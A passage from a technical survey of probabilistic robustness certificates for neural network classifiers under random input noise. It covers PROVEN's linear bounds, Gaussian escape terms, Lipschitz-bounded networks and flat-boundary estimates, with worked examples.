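4. Evaluate the tail formula with this ε. The trial succeeds if the result is at most η.
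5. Try a larger ε after a success and a smaller one after a failure, until the two are close enough. Report the largest ε that succeeded.

The procedure still counts as closed-form because it searches over a single number, ε, and not over inputs. Step 2 takes almost all the computation, and the worst-case certificate needs that step anyway. Weng and colleagues describe the extra computation as a few additional binary searches.

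Step 2 has to be repeated for every trial. Reusing the linear bounds from a smaller box would invalidate the certificate, because the noise could then reach inputs where g_L exceeds the true margin.

Passing the test at one ε doesn't guarantee passing at every smaller ε when the procedure recomputes the bounds, because CROWN's slopes in deeper layers can jump between 0 and 1 as the box changes. Bisection may therefore miss the largest ε that would pass, but the ε it reports is still valid because it passed the test. The certificate also covers noise with a smaller range, because that noise stays inside the original box, so the same g_L remains valid and Hoeffding's bound only gets smaller.

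PROVEN describes the noise in its experiments inconsistently. It says that the bounded noise lies within the worst-case radius of each clean pixel value. Taken literally, this would make a probabilistic bound unnecessary, since such noise can never change the prediction. The larger ε in the results would then be the size of a box that extends beyond the range of the noise, rather than the noise level.

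The reported values make sense only if the range of the noise grows with ε. The paper's corollary for bounded noise uses the range from −ε to ε, and Weng and colleagues write the noise distribution as D_ε in their conference slides. The code used for the experiments could show which range they used. The conference paper gives a web address for the code, but Wang and Tsiotras (2025) reported in *BaB-prob* that it was not public and wrote their own version for comparison.

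### A two-input network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to calculate everything exactly. Let the margin be

g(x) = 2.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

let x₀ be the origin, and let both inputs receive independent uniform noise between −1.5 and 1.5. The clean margin is 2.5.

The prediction fails only near the corner where x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is −1.5. When x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it fails if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.5, a region with an area of 0.0625. When x₁ + x₂ > 0, the two ReLUs partly cancel and the prediction fails if x₂ ≤ −1.25, which adds an area of 0.03125. The square has an area of 9, so the true failure probability is 0.09375/9, or about 1.04%.

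Now apply the procedure. For a box of radius ε, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2ε to 2ε. The second ReLU has a negative weight, so it gets its upper line, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. The first has a positive weight and gets a lower line, α(x₁ + x₂). Together they give

g_L(x) = 2.5 − ε + (α − 1/2)x₁ + (α + 1/2)x₂.

The table shows results for three slopes. The last three columns give upper bounds on the failure probability at ε = 1.5. The first is the exact probability that g_L is zero or negative, the second uses the sharper exponential formula for uniform noise, and the third uses Hoeffding's inequality.

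| Slope α | g_L at ε = 1.5 | Worst-case radius | Exact for g_L | Uniform formula | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 | 1.25 | 5.6% | 26.4% | 64.1% |
| 1/2 (Fast-Lin) | 1 + x₂ | 1.25 | 16.7% | 51.3% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 1 + x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 | 0.83 | 27.8% | 76.6% | 91.5% |

Every entry is a valid bound, but even the best is more than five times the true value. With slope 0, the relaxation gap raises the figure from 1.04% to 5.6%, and the tail gap of Hoeffding's inequality raises it to 64.1%. Wang and Tsiotras call PROVEN sound but incomplete because it cannot certify every true claim. In this example, no entry in the table proves that the failure probability is below 2%, although it is.

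Every slope from 0 to 1/2 gives the same worst-case radius, 1.25, because the absolute weights of g_L always add up to 1. This radius is also the exact distance at which an attacker can first change the prediction. A worst-case analysis therefore doesn't separate these slopes, but the exact failure bound rises steadily from 5.6% at slope 0 to 16.7% at slope 1/2. The bound rises because g_L spreads its weight less evenly as the slope increases. ‖a_L‖₂ grows from 0.71 at slope 0, where both inputs have equal weight, to 1 at slope 1/2, where g_L depends on x₂ alone and the noise in the two inputs can't average out.

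The best relaxation for a worst-case certificate may not be the best for a probabilistic one. If x₁ + 0.9x₂ replaces x₁ + x₂ in the first ReLU, slope 1/2 gives the larger worst-case radius (1.28 versus 1.25) but a much worse exact failure bound at ε = 1.5 (14.9% versus 5.6%).

CROWN's rule does badly in the original example. Both neurons have a value of zero at the clean input, so u equals |l| and the rule picks slope 1, the worst of the three on every measure. This tie comes from placing x₀ at the origin, but the result illustrates a general weakness. The rule minimises an area for each neuron separately and ignores how the neurons' errors combine in the margin. It still often works well. On larger ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues measured worst-case radii 19% to 26% above those of Fast-Lin.

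Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so one can choose the slopes to suit the noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) do something close to this in *PREMAP*. They adjust the slopes to maximise the volume of inputs that the linear bounds prove safe, whereas worst-case methods use only the single worst point. For noise uniform in the box, the share of the volume proved safe is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability that the prediction holds. The search compares slopes on random samples, but the linear bounds are valid whatever slopes it returns.

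One can also use several lower functions at once, because a failure requires all of them to be zero or negative. Combining slopes 0 and 1 in the example lowers the exact bound to 3.7%, even though slope 1 is the worst choice on its own. Hoeffding's inequality has no equally simple form for such a joint event, so the tighter bound usually has no closed form.

### Why more inputs help less than for a linear score

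Two inputs are too few for Hoeffding's inequality to be useful. At η = 0.0001 and slope 0, the procedure certifies an ε of only 0.62, half the worst-case radius. As the number of inputs grows, the bound improves rapidly for a linear score. It also improves for a network, but the relaxation limits how much.

To see this, take an image of 784 pixels and let x₁ be the average of one half of the pixels and x₂ the average of the other half. The margin is the same function of x₁ and x₂ as before. Each average still ranges from −ε to ε, so the neuron ranges, the lines and the worst-case radius of 1.25 are unchanged. With slope 0, the weights on the individual pixels are all 1/784 in size. Hence ‖a_L‖₁ is 1 and ‖a_L‖₂ is 1/28, and the test at η = 0.0001 becomes

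2.5 − ε ≥ 4.292 × ε/28.

The largest solution is ε = 2.16, about 1.7 times the worst-case radius. For a linear score with equally spread weights, the corresponding factor was 6.5.

The difference comes from the term −ε on the left. The upper line for the second ReLU has to stay above it even when x₁ − x₂ equals 2ε, which happens only if every pixel in one half rises by ε and every pixel in the other half falls by ε. Independent noise essentially never produces this case and usually leaves x₁ − x₂ near its clean value. But because the line must cover the case, it lies ε above the ReLU at the clean input. A wider box therefore lowers μ_L even before accounting for the noise.

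At ε = 2.5, μ_L reaches zero and the certificate fails for every η, however many pixels the image has. In this example, the certified ε cannot exceed twice the worst-case radius. The actual network tolerates far more noise. If we treat the two averages as Gaussian, the failure probability under uniform noise reaches 1 in 10,000 only at an ε of about 17.

The same effect appears in trained networks. For one five-layer CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues report a certified ε of 0.00264 at η = 0.0001 and 0.00265 at η = 0.95. Allowing a 95% chance of failure barely increases the certified ε, so a sharper tail inequality cannot increase it much either. Any large improvement for that network has to come from better linear bounds.

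### From one rival to all of them

Theorem 3.1 covers a single rival class t, but a certificate for the prediction has to cover all K − 1 rivals. Worst-case and probabilistic certificates do this differently.

For worst-case perturbations, one computes a radius for each rival class and takes the smallest. Boopathy and colleagues call the radius for one rival "targeted" and the radius for all of them "untargeted". Taking the smallest does not weaken the guarantee, because a perturbation smaller than every targeted radius cannot make any rival win.

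Probabilities of failure, however, can accumulate, so the probabilistic certificate adds up the bounds for the individual rivals:

failure probability ≤ the sum over t of exp(−μ_t²/(2ε²‖a_t‖₂²)).

Here μ_t and a_t belong to the lower function for rival t, and every μ_t must be positive. Step 2 of the procedure then produces one lower function per rival, and step 4 compares the sum with η. The neuron ranges inside the network are the same for all rivals, so only the final back-substitution must be repeated for each one.

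The equal split from the linear example, which gives each rival η/(K − 1), is simpler. For a fixed linear score with equal margins and weights of equal norm, it multiplies the certified ε by √(ln(1/η)/ln((K − 1)/η)). At η = 0.0001, this reduces ε by about 10% for ten classes, as in the earlier example, and by 24% for 1,000 classes.

The loss is usually smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, rivals are seldom equally close, and the exponential formula makes the bounds for distant ones negligible. If the nearest rival has a bound of 0.0001, a rival with twice the ratio μ_t/‖a_t‖₂ has a bound of 10⁻¹⁶. Gaining from this requires comparing the sum of the bounds with η instead of splitting η equally among the rivals. Second, in a network, the relaxation makes ε less sensitive to η. If the 784-pixel network had nine rivals with the same form of margin, its certified ε would fall only from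 2.16 to 2.13.

Adding the bounds counts a noise draw more than once if several rival classes outscore the predicted class on that draw. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in PREMAP by intersecting the regions that the separate linear bounds prove safe. Under uniform noise, the intersection's share of the box gives a guarantee at least as good as the one from adding the linear bounds' exact failure probabilities. But the intersection is a many-sided region with one dimension per pixel, and computing its volume exactly takes a lot of computation, while the sum needs only one exponential per rival.

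## Gaussian noise has no maximum size

PROVEN's linear bounds are guaranteed only inside a box around the clean input, and Gaussian noise can push the input outside any such box. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) treats possibly unbounded noise as one difference between probabilistic and worst-case verification. A valid certificate must either account for noisy inputs outside the box or use a bound that holds for every input.

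### PROVEN's three-sigma rule

Corollary 3.3 of PROVEN applies the Gaussian formula for a linear score to g_L. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, it gives

failure probability against one rival ≈ Φ(−μ_L/σ_L), where σ_L² = a_LΣa_Lᵀ.

The formula is exact for a linear score, so the approximation comes from using g_L outside the box. To limit the error, Weng and colleagues cap the variance so that 99.7% of the noise lies inside the box, which they call the 3-σ rule. In their experiments, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of at most a third of the worst-case radius.

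A single pixel stays within its limits with probability 99.7%, but the linear bounds are guaranteed only when all n pixels do so at once. If the noise is independent across pixels, this happens with probability 0.9973ⁿ.

| Input | n | Chance that all pixels stay within 3σ | Box radius for an escape probability of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST image | 784 | 12% | 5.29σ |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.025% | 5.53σ |
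| 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ | 6.18σ |

On average, the noise is more than three standard deviations from its mean in about two pixels of an MNIST image and eight values of a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly every noisy CIFAR-10 image is therefore outside the region where the linear bounds are known to hold.

The formula can then be badly wrong. For example, two ReLUs per pixel are enough to build a network whose margin is 1 while every pixel stays within b of its clean value, but drops steeply once any pixel goes further. Inside the box of radius b, all of these ReLUs output zero, so g_L equals 1 everywhere and PROVEN's formula gives a failure probability of zero. But with σ = b/3 and 784 pixels, the prediction changes on nearly 88% of draws. Trained networks seldom behave so abruptly, but a certificate must hold even for those that do.

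The experiments can be read more generously, because the ε that PROVEN certifies is larger than the worst-case radius. If σ stays at a third of the worst-case radius, the final box extends beyond 3σ. For a two-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLUs, Weng and colleagues report a worst-case radius of 0.04565 and a certified ε of 0.06975 for independent Gaussian noise. The box then extends to 4.6σ, and the noise leaves it about 0.36% of the time, 36 times the tolerated 0.01%. If the same network uses arctan instead of ReLU, the box extends to 16σ and the noise practically never leaves it. But for a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, whose colour images measure 64 by 64 pixels, the box extends only to 3.05σ and almost every draw leaves it. These figures are only indicative because they use averages over many images. Even on this reading, only some of the reported values are valid certificates.

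Weng and colleagues also tested correlated Gaussian noise, and the certified ε at η = 0.0001 differed from its value for independent noise by at most about 0.2%. This shows only that the covariance matrices they tested barely changed σ_L. A flicker common to all pixels would change σ_L more.

### Adding the probability of leaving the box

The repair takes one extra term. If the prediction fails against a rival, then either the noisy input is outside the box, or it is inside and g_L is zero or negative there. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives

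failure probability ≤ Φ(−μ_L/σ_L) + P(X lies outside the box).

For noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixels, the second term is at most 2nΦ(−ε/σ). This bound holds under any correlation because it adds up each pixel's separate probability of leaving the box. For a given σ, the probability that at least one pixel leaves is highest when the noise is independent. This follows from Šidák's inequality, which states that jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero are at least as likely to all stay within symmetric limits as independent ones with the same variances. If all pixels share a single Gaussian shift, a box with ε = 3.9σ keeps the escape probability below 0.0001 for any image size.

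Gaussian tails fall quickly, so the box grows slowly with the number of input values. An image with 192 times as many values as an MNIST image needs a radius only 17% larger. With several rival classes, the escape term counts only once because all the linear bounds hold in the same box.

The larger box still has a price, because it loosens the linear bounds. Consider again the 784-pixel network with two hidden neurons, whose lower function has μ_L = 2.5 − ε and σ_L = σ/28. Let the total failure probability be at most 0.0001, with half for each term. The box must then extend to 5.41σ, and the remaining condition is

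2.5 − 5.41σ ≥ 3.89σ/28.

The largest solution is σ = 0.45, compared with 0.80 under the three-sigma rule. The best split between the two terms improves the result by less than 2%.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem using a method that takes more computation and divides the input space into many regions. The method starts from a bounded region that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. Its lower limit on reliability counts only the parts it proves safe, so any draw outside the starting region counts as a possible failure. Wang and Tsiotras also use a high-probability region in BaB-prob.

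For correlated noise, Li and colleagues align their regions with the covariance matrix. The closed-form method can do the same by writing the noise as a linear function of independent Gaussian sources, adding that function to the front of the network as a linear layer, and drawing the box around the sources. If a few sources cause all the noise, as with flicker, the box has only a few dimensions and excludes combinations of pixel changes that cannot occur.

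### Ranges for neurons instead of pixels

As with bounded noise, a box around the pixels gives a loose bound because it includes corners that the noise almost never reaches. For a first-layer neuron with weights w, the box allows a change of up to 5.29σ‖w‖₁ in a 784-pixel image. But the neuron's value is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which is 28 times smaller than σ‖w‖₁ when the weights all have the same magnitude.

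One can therefore set the ranges for the neurons directly. Choose a number k and give each first-layer neuron a range of k standard deviations on either side of its clean value. Place the lines around the ReLUs as usual. Back-substitution then encloses each neuron in the next layer between two linear functions of the input, both of which are Gaussian. The lower end of that neuron's range is the mean of the lower function minus k of its standard deviations, and the upper end follows in the same way from the upper function. After all the layers, the result is

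failure probability ≤ Φ(−μ_L/σ_L) + 2NΦ(−k),

where N is the number of neurons. The second term bounds the probability that any of the 2N linear functions goes past its limit. If none does, every range is correct, and so g_L is below the margin. For 10,000 neurons, k = 5.85 keeps this term at 0.00005.

In the 784-pixel example, this raises the certified σ from 0.45 to 8.6. The network's true failure probability reaches 0.0001 at a σ of about 9.8, so almost all of the earlier looseness came from the box. Deeper networks should gain less, because the errors of the ReLU lines still build up from layer to layer. The calculation needs no more back-substitutions than PROVEN's, and only the standard deviations change when the noise is correlated. For bounded noise, Hoeffding's inequality can be used to set the ranges in the same way.

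### Truncated noise

Another option is to certify truncated Gaussian noise, which is bounded because the noise is redrawn whenever any pixel leaves the box. PROVEN's formula then needs no escape term and is a guaranteed bound exactly as written, provided that μ_L is positive. This again follows from Šidák's inequality, which implies that keeping only the draws inside the box never makes a large value of |a_L·Z| more likely. By symmetry, the same is true of large negative values of a_L·Z alone.

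The three-sigma rule therefore gives a valid certificate for Gaussian noise cut off at three standard deviations, but not for ordinary Gaussian noise. For an MNIST image, the certificate covers only the 12% of ordinary Gaussian draws in which the noise in every pixel stays within three standard deviations.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to truncated Gaussian noise, because the noise is bounded, but it ignores most of what is known about the noise's distribution. Barreto, Marchal and Arbel (2024) proved in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for truncated Gaussian and exponential random variables* that a truncated Gaussian is strictly sub-Gaussian if and only if the truncation is symmetric around the mean. When it is symmetric, the variance of the truncated noise can replace ε² in Hoeffding's formula. With a cut at 3σ, this replaces 9σ² with 0.973σ², which makes the certified σ about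 three times as large for a fixed linear function. PROVEN's Gaussian formula is tighter, but the variance version is useful when the input also contains other independent noise with a known sub-Gaussian bound, because the variances add.

Truncating the noise on only one side has a different effect. Redrawing every negative value of a black pixel raises the pixel's mean by 0.80σ and lowers its variance to 0.36σ², but by Barreto and colleagues' formula, the exponential bound must still use σ².

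### Clipped noise

Image software usually clips impossible values instead of redrawing them. Under Gaussian noise, clipping raises the mean of a black pixel by 0.40σ. The shift shrinks quickly away from the limits and is less than 0.01σ for a pixel two standard deviations above black. But most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so clipping changes the average noisy image.

These small shifts can add up across the pixels. In the earlier linear example, all 784 weights are 1/28, the margin is 0.5, and the exact formula allows σ = 0.1344 at η = 0.0001. If every pixel of the clean image is white, clipping lowers each pixel by 0.054 on average, and the mean margin drops from 0.5 to about −1.0. The prediction then fails on almost every draw, although the certificate allows a failure rate of only one in 10,000.

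To correct for this, one calculates the mean of each clipped pixel, which has an exact formula, and evaluates g_L at the resulting average image. Call the result m_L. The distance between two values never increases when one clips both, a property that *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses in a related proof. Hence clipping cannot make the noise in g_L more spread out in the sense that matters for the exponential bound. If m_L is positive, this gives

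failure probability ≤ exp(−m_L²/(2σ²‖a_L‖₂²)) + P(the noise leaves the box)

for independent noise. The first term follows from the concentration inequality below. Clipping also brings a benefit, since a black pixel can only move up and a white one only down. The box needs to cover only half of the original range for such pixels, which tightens the linear bounds.

To also allow for rounding to 8-bit brightness levels, one can widen the box by the largest rounding error, 1/510, and subtract ‖a_L‖₁/510 from m_L. In the linear example, this subtracts 0.055, about a tenth of the clean margin.

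### Bounds that hold for every input

A Lipschitz constant makes the box unnecessary. Suppose that moving the input by a Euclidean distance s never changes the margin by more than Ls, anywhere in the input space. The standard Gaussian concentration inequality says that such a function seldom falls far below its mean. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−m²/(2L²σ²)),

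where m is the mean margin under noise and must be positive. The inequality needs no information about the network except L and m. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use this kind of concentration as an assumption about data, under the name isoperimetry, and note that Gaussian distributions satisfy it.

The number of inputs does not appear in the bound. For a linear margin, L is ‖a‖₂ and m is the clean margin, so the result is the usual exponential bound on a Gaussian tail. A sharper version uses the median margin M and bounds the failure probability by Φ(−M/(Lσ)), which is exact for linear margins.

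The bound depends on m and L only through their ratio, m/L. Von Berg and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's scores changes L without changing any prediction, so L alone is a poor measure of robustness. They also show that the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive where the prediction holds and negative elsewhere, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Applying the concentration inequality to this distance would avoid the problem of scale, but for a trained network its mean under noise is even harder to calculate than the mean margin.

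### The length of Gaussian noise

The concentration bound requires m, which is usually unknown. One pass through the network gives the clean margin g(x₀), but the average margin under noise can be lower. The constant L guarantees only that the margin falls by at most L times the length of the noise vector.

In n dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian noise vector is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so for large n the length is close to σ√n. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7σ whatever the value of n, so the relative variation shrinks as n grows. For an MNIST image (n = 784), nearly every noise vector has a length within a few σ of 28σ, even though its largest single coordinate is usually between 3σ and 4σ.

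The average length is at most σ√n, so m is at least g(x₀) − Lσ√n. Writing r = g(x₀)/L for the certified Euclidean radius, one gets

failure probability ≤ exp(−(r/σ − √n)²/2), provided that r > σ√n.

If r is smaller than σ√n, this bound puts no useful limit on the failure probability. Even above that threshold, the concentration inequality is unnecessary, because the worst-case certificate covers every noise draw shorter than r. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the noise is longer than r, which has an exact formula. To keep that probability at or below 0.0001, r must be at least 30.7σ when n = 784 and 58.1σ when n = 3,072.

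No tighter bound follows from g(x₀) and L alone. Consider a margin that falls at rate L in every direction from x₀, like a cone. The prediction changes exactly when the noise has length at least r. With n = 784 and r = 27σ, this happens about 92% of the time, whereas for a linear margin with the same radius the probability is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Both margins have the same value at x₀ and the same Lipschitz constant, so any guarantee based only on those two numbers must also hold for the cone.

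Sampling can distinguish them cheaply. Run the network on N noisy inputs and average the margins. This average is a function of all the noise draws together, with Lipschitz constant L/√N, so the same concentration inequality applies to it. With sampling confidence 1 − δ, the true mean m is at least

the sample average − Lσ√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

For N = 100 and δ = 0.00001, the deduction is 0.48Lσ, so a sample average of 4.78Lσ is enough to certify a failure probability of at most 0.0001. Counting failures in 100 runs could not certify a probability that small. However, the result is no longer a closed-form bound.

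### What Lipschitz-bounded networks offer

The concentration bound also needs a guaranteed value of L. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is valid, but it is usually far too large for ordinary networks. Even the true constant can be large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show a ResNet-56 whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its L is at least about 146. *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* instead uses estimates of how fast the network varies at its training points. The resulting tail probabilities matched the observed robustness well on several datasets, but they are not certificates, because the network may vary faster elsewhere.

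Lipschitz-bounded networks don't need the estimate because each layer is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An orthogonal weight matrix, for example, meets this limit because it preserves lengths. Composing such layers gives a network whose constant is also at most 1. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the score vector, so dividing the margin by √2 gives a certified Euclidean radius from a single pass through the network.

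Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table combines their results with the requirement on the length of the noise. The third column gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. The last column gives the largest σ for which that radius guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.0001. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels.

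| Dataset | Certified radius | Share of images | Guaranteed σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.0024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 55.8% | 0.0072 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% | 0.00036 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 0.0025 |

All of these noise levels are below two steps on the 256-level brightness scale. If the noise left the mean margin equal to the clean one, the concentration bound would allow about 13 times as much noise against a single rival on CIFAR-10 and 91 times as much on ImageNet. But using that bound requires a guaranteed lower limit on the mean margin, which a single pass does not provide.

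Certificates that limit the largest change to any pixel suit Gaussian noise better than Euclidean ones. With n = 3,072, a radius of 5.53σ per pixel is enough for an escape probability of 0.0001, while a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 58.1σ. However, networks with a known Lipschitz constant are harder to build when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that on some simple datasets of binary inputs, standard Lipschitz networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2n) per coordinate, although a radius of 1/2 is possible in principle. The paper's own design, SortNet, avoids this limit by sorting values inside the network.

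The approach also excludes many current models. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on it. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A certificate is also reliable only if L is calculated correctly. Power iteration, a common algorithm, approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a flawed certifier labeled 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. They add that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes its constant depend on numerical accuracy throughout training. Underestimating L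 would also invalidate the probabilistic bound, since L appears squared in its exponent.

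## Estimates that assume a nearly flat decision boundary

PROVEN's linear bounds and the Lipschitz bounds rely on properties proved for every input in a region. Earlier work instead assumed that the decision boundary is nearly flat. If the boundary were a flat surface at Euclidean distance r from x₀, independent Gaussian noise would change the prediction with probability Φ(−r/σ), as for a linear score. Several methods apply this formula, or a similar one, to networks whose boundaries are only roughly flat, so their estimates are approximate and can be too low.

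### Noise robustness as a multiple of the distance

Franceschi and colleagues give the noise vector V a known, fixed distribution and vary its scale α. They define the noise robustness at x₀ as the smallest α at which adding αV to x₀ changes the prediction with probability at least η. Their theorems compare this smallest scale with the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier with weights a, and Gaussian V with covariance matrix Σ, the ratio α/r lies between

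1/√(2 ln(1/η)) and 1/√(1 − √(3η)),

both multiplied by ‖a‖₂/√(aΣaᵀ), for any η below 1/3. The lower constant comes from the exponential bound on a Gaussian tail. At η = 0.015, the two constants are 0.35 and 1.13, and the exact value is 0.46. As η shrinks, the exact value falls towards zero but the upper constant only falls to 1, so the upper bound says little about rare failures.

The companion theorem covers noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, which contains all vectors whose ℓp norm, (|z₁|ᵖ + … + |zₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), is at most α. Setting p = ∞ gives uniform noise in a box, and p = 1 gives sparse noise, in which a few pixels change a lot. If r_p is the distance to the boundary in the same norm, α/r_p lies between

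C√η and 1/√(c − √(c′η)),

both multiplied by n^(1/p)‖a‖_q/‖a‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The constants C, c and c′ are the same for every classifier and every n, but the theorem gives no numbers for them. The theorem holds only for η below c²/c′, which is therefore unspecified too.

For typical weights, both theorems make the ratio roughly proportional to √n. A random direction in n dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so only about 1/√n of a random vector's length points towards the boundary, and noise must be about r√n long to move the input a distance r towards it. For p = 2 the multiplier is √n whatever the weights. For random weights, it is about 0.8√n under box noise and grows slightly faster under sparse noise, as √(2n ln n). The √n factor disappears if Gaussian noise is measured by its standard deviation per pixel, σ, because noise of length σ√n typically moves the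 input only σ towards the boundary.

Correlated Gaussian noise with a total variance of 1 also gives a ratio of order √n, provided the weights are not aligned with the directions in which the noise is strongest or weakest.

### How flat the boundary has to be

To extend the theorems to networks, Franceschi and colleagues define a "locally approximately flat" boundary. The definition uses the plane that touches the boundary at the point nearest to x₀, which is a distance r away. Two parallel planes lie on either side of it, one closer to x₀ by a fraction γ of r and the other farther away by the same amount. The boundary is approximately flat out to radius R if, within R of x₀, the classifier predicts the same class as at x₀ for every input on x₀'s side of the closer plane and a different class for every input beyond the farther plane.

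Under this condition, the lower bounds shrink by a factor of 1 − γ and the upper bounds grow by a factor of 1 + γ. The gradient of the margin (the vector of its rates of change) at the nearest boundary point replaces the weights. Gaussian noise can fall outside the ball of radius R, so the theorem for Gaussian noise also evaluates its lower constant at η/2 and its upper constant at 3η/2.

The difficulty is that R must be large. The condition must hold out to the size of the noise that causes failures, which is typically √n times the distance to the boundary, or 388 times for a 224-by-224 colour image.

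Fawzi and colleagues, who had introduced the √n rule for networks two years earlier, stated the requirement as a limit on curvature. At every point of the boundary, a ball of radius ρ must fit on each side, touching the boundary there. For random noise, their theorem needs ρ to be at least 5n times r, the distance to the boundary, and larger still for the result to hold with high probability. The factor n arises because random noise travels about √n × r sideways. At a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius ρ departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2ρ), so the departure for random noise is about nr²/(2ρ), which is a tenth of r when ρ = 5nr. For the 224-by-224 image, ρ must exceed 750,000r.

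Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead. The slices looked nearly straight except where the regions of three classes meet. In one set of slices, the measured curvature was low enough for the estimate to apply to an attacker restricted to a random subspace of n/1,000 dimensions. For the estimate to apply to purely random noise, the boundary would have to be flatter by at least a factor of n/1,000, or about 150 for these images.

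### Tests on trained classifiers

The predictions were nevertheless accurate in several tests. Fawzi and colleagues measured how far an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace had to move an image to change its prediction, and divided that distance by the predicted √(n/m) × r. With m equal to 1% of n, the ratio averaged 1.04 for two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, and 1.05 and 1.10 for the small network LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It varied more between individual images, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST.

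Franceschi and colleagues tested uniform noise at a failure level of 1.5%. They trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 84% accuracy. The theorem does not specify its constants, so they fitted a single number, 0.72, to the measured robustness of 1,000 images. The resulting formula matched the measurements closely for every p they tried. With the same value of 0.72, it also predicted the measured robustness of VGG-19 well on 200 ImageNet images.

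The fitted number has no theoretical derivation. For box noise, it gives a robustness of 0.41√n × r_∞. By the normal approximation, a perfectly flat boundary facing a random direction would give 0.64√n × r_∞ at the same failure level. The fit therefore accounts for some of the difference between real classifiers and the idealised one.

The formula also predicts how coarsely one can round an image's brightness levels without changing the classifier's prediction. If rounding errors behave like uniform noise, VGG-19 tolerates steps of about 315 × r_∞. If an attacker can change the prediction by altering each pixel by a tenth of a brightness level, the prediction should therefore survive rounding in steps of about 32 levels, which leaves about 8 of the usual 256 levels and takes 3 bits per value. Franceschi and colleagues compared these predictions with the measured limits for 8,000 ImageNet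 images and found good agreement. Many images kept their prediction at 3 bits despite visible distortion.

Their last test used Gaussian noise that depends on the image, added only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to brightness and the same total variance for every image. At a failure level of 15%, they predicted that α/r would lie between ½√n and 2√n. Across 30,000 ImageNet images, most averages were in this range, but images with many white pixels could exceed the upper limit. They think this is probably because white pixels are often background, which has little effect on the classifier's output. The prediction underestimated robustness in these cases, but the same assumption of a typical direction would have overestimated it if the noise had fallen on the pixels that matter most.

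All the VGG-19 predictions depend on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. No formula gives this distance for a network, so Franceschi and colleagues estimated it as the length of the smallest successful attack that a search algorithm found. The true distance may be shorter, which would make the predicted robustness too high.

### Linearizing the network itself

A more recent method needs no search for the nearest boundary point. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, replace each margin with a linear function and calculate the probability that all of them stay positive. For every rival t, they compute

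z_t = g_t(x₀)/(σ‖∇g_t(x₀)‖₂),

where ∇g_t is the gradient of the margin. This is the estimated distance to that rival's boundary in standard deviations. The prediction holds if a set of K − 1 standard Gaussian variables all stay below their z_t, where the correlation between two of the variables is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a linear classifier the result is exact, and it avoids the double counting that comes from adding up the rivals' failure probabilities.

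This multivariate normal probability has no closed form in general, so software evaluates it numerically, by sampling in K − 1 dimensions instead of n. Han and colleagues also offer a closed-form substitute based on the sigmoid function:

probability that the prediction holds ≈ 1/(1 + Σ exp(−z_t)).

The sigmoid approximation tracked the normal probability well on a CIFAR-10 network, but it is inaccurate for rare failures. With one rival class and z = 3.719, the normal formula gives a failure probability of 0.01%, while the sigmoid gives 2.4%.

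The gradient at the clean image describes how the margins change only very close to that image. Han and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which averages the margins and their gradients over a few noisy copies of the image. As the number of copies grows, this approaches the linear approximation to the margins with the smallest mean squared error under the noise.

For margins with a quadratic term, they also derive limits on the estimation error, but these limits multiply the contributions of the different rivals. A single rival with a linear margin would make the product zero, however curved the other margins were, so the limits cannot be right for more than two classes. The contributions should be added. For one rival, a margin of the form c + u·z + zAzᵀ, and A with no negative eigenvalues, the error of the gradient version is at most about

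nσλ/(√(2π)‖u‖₂),

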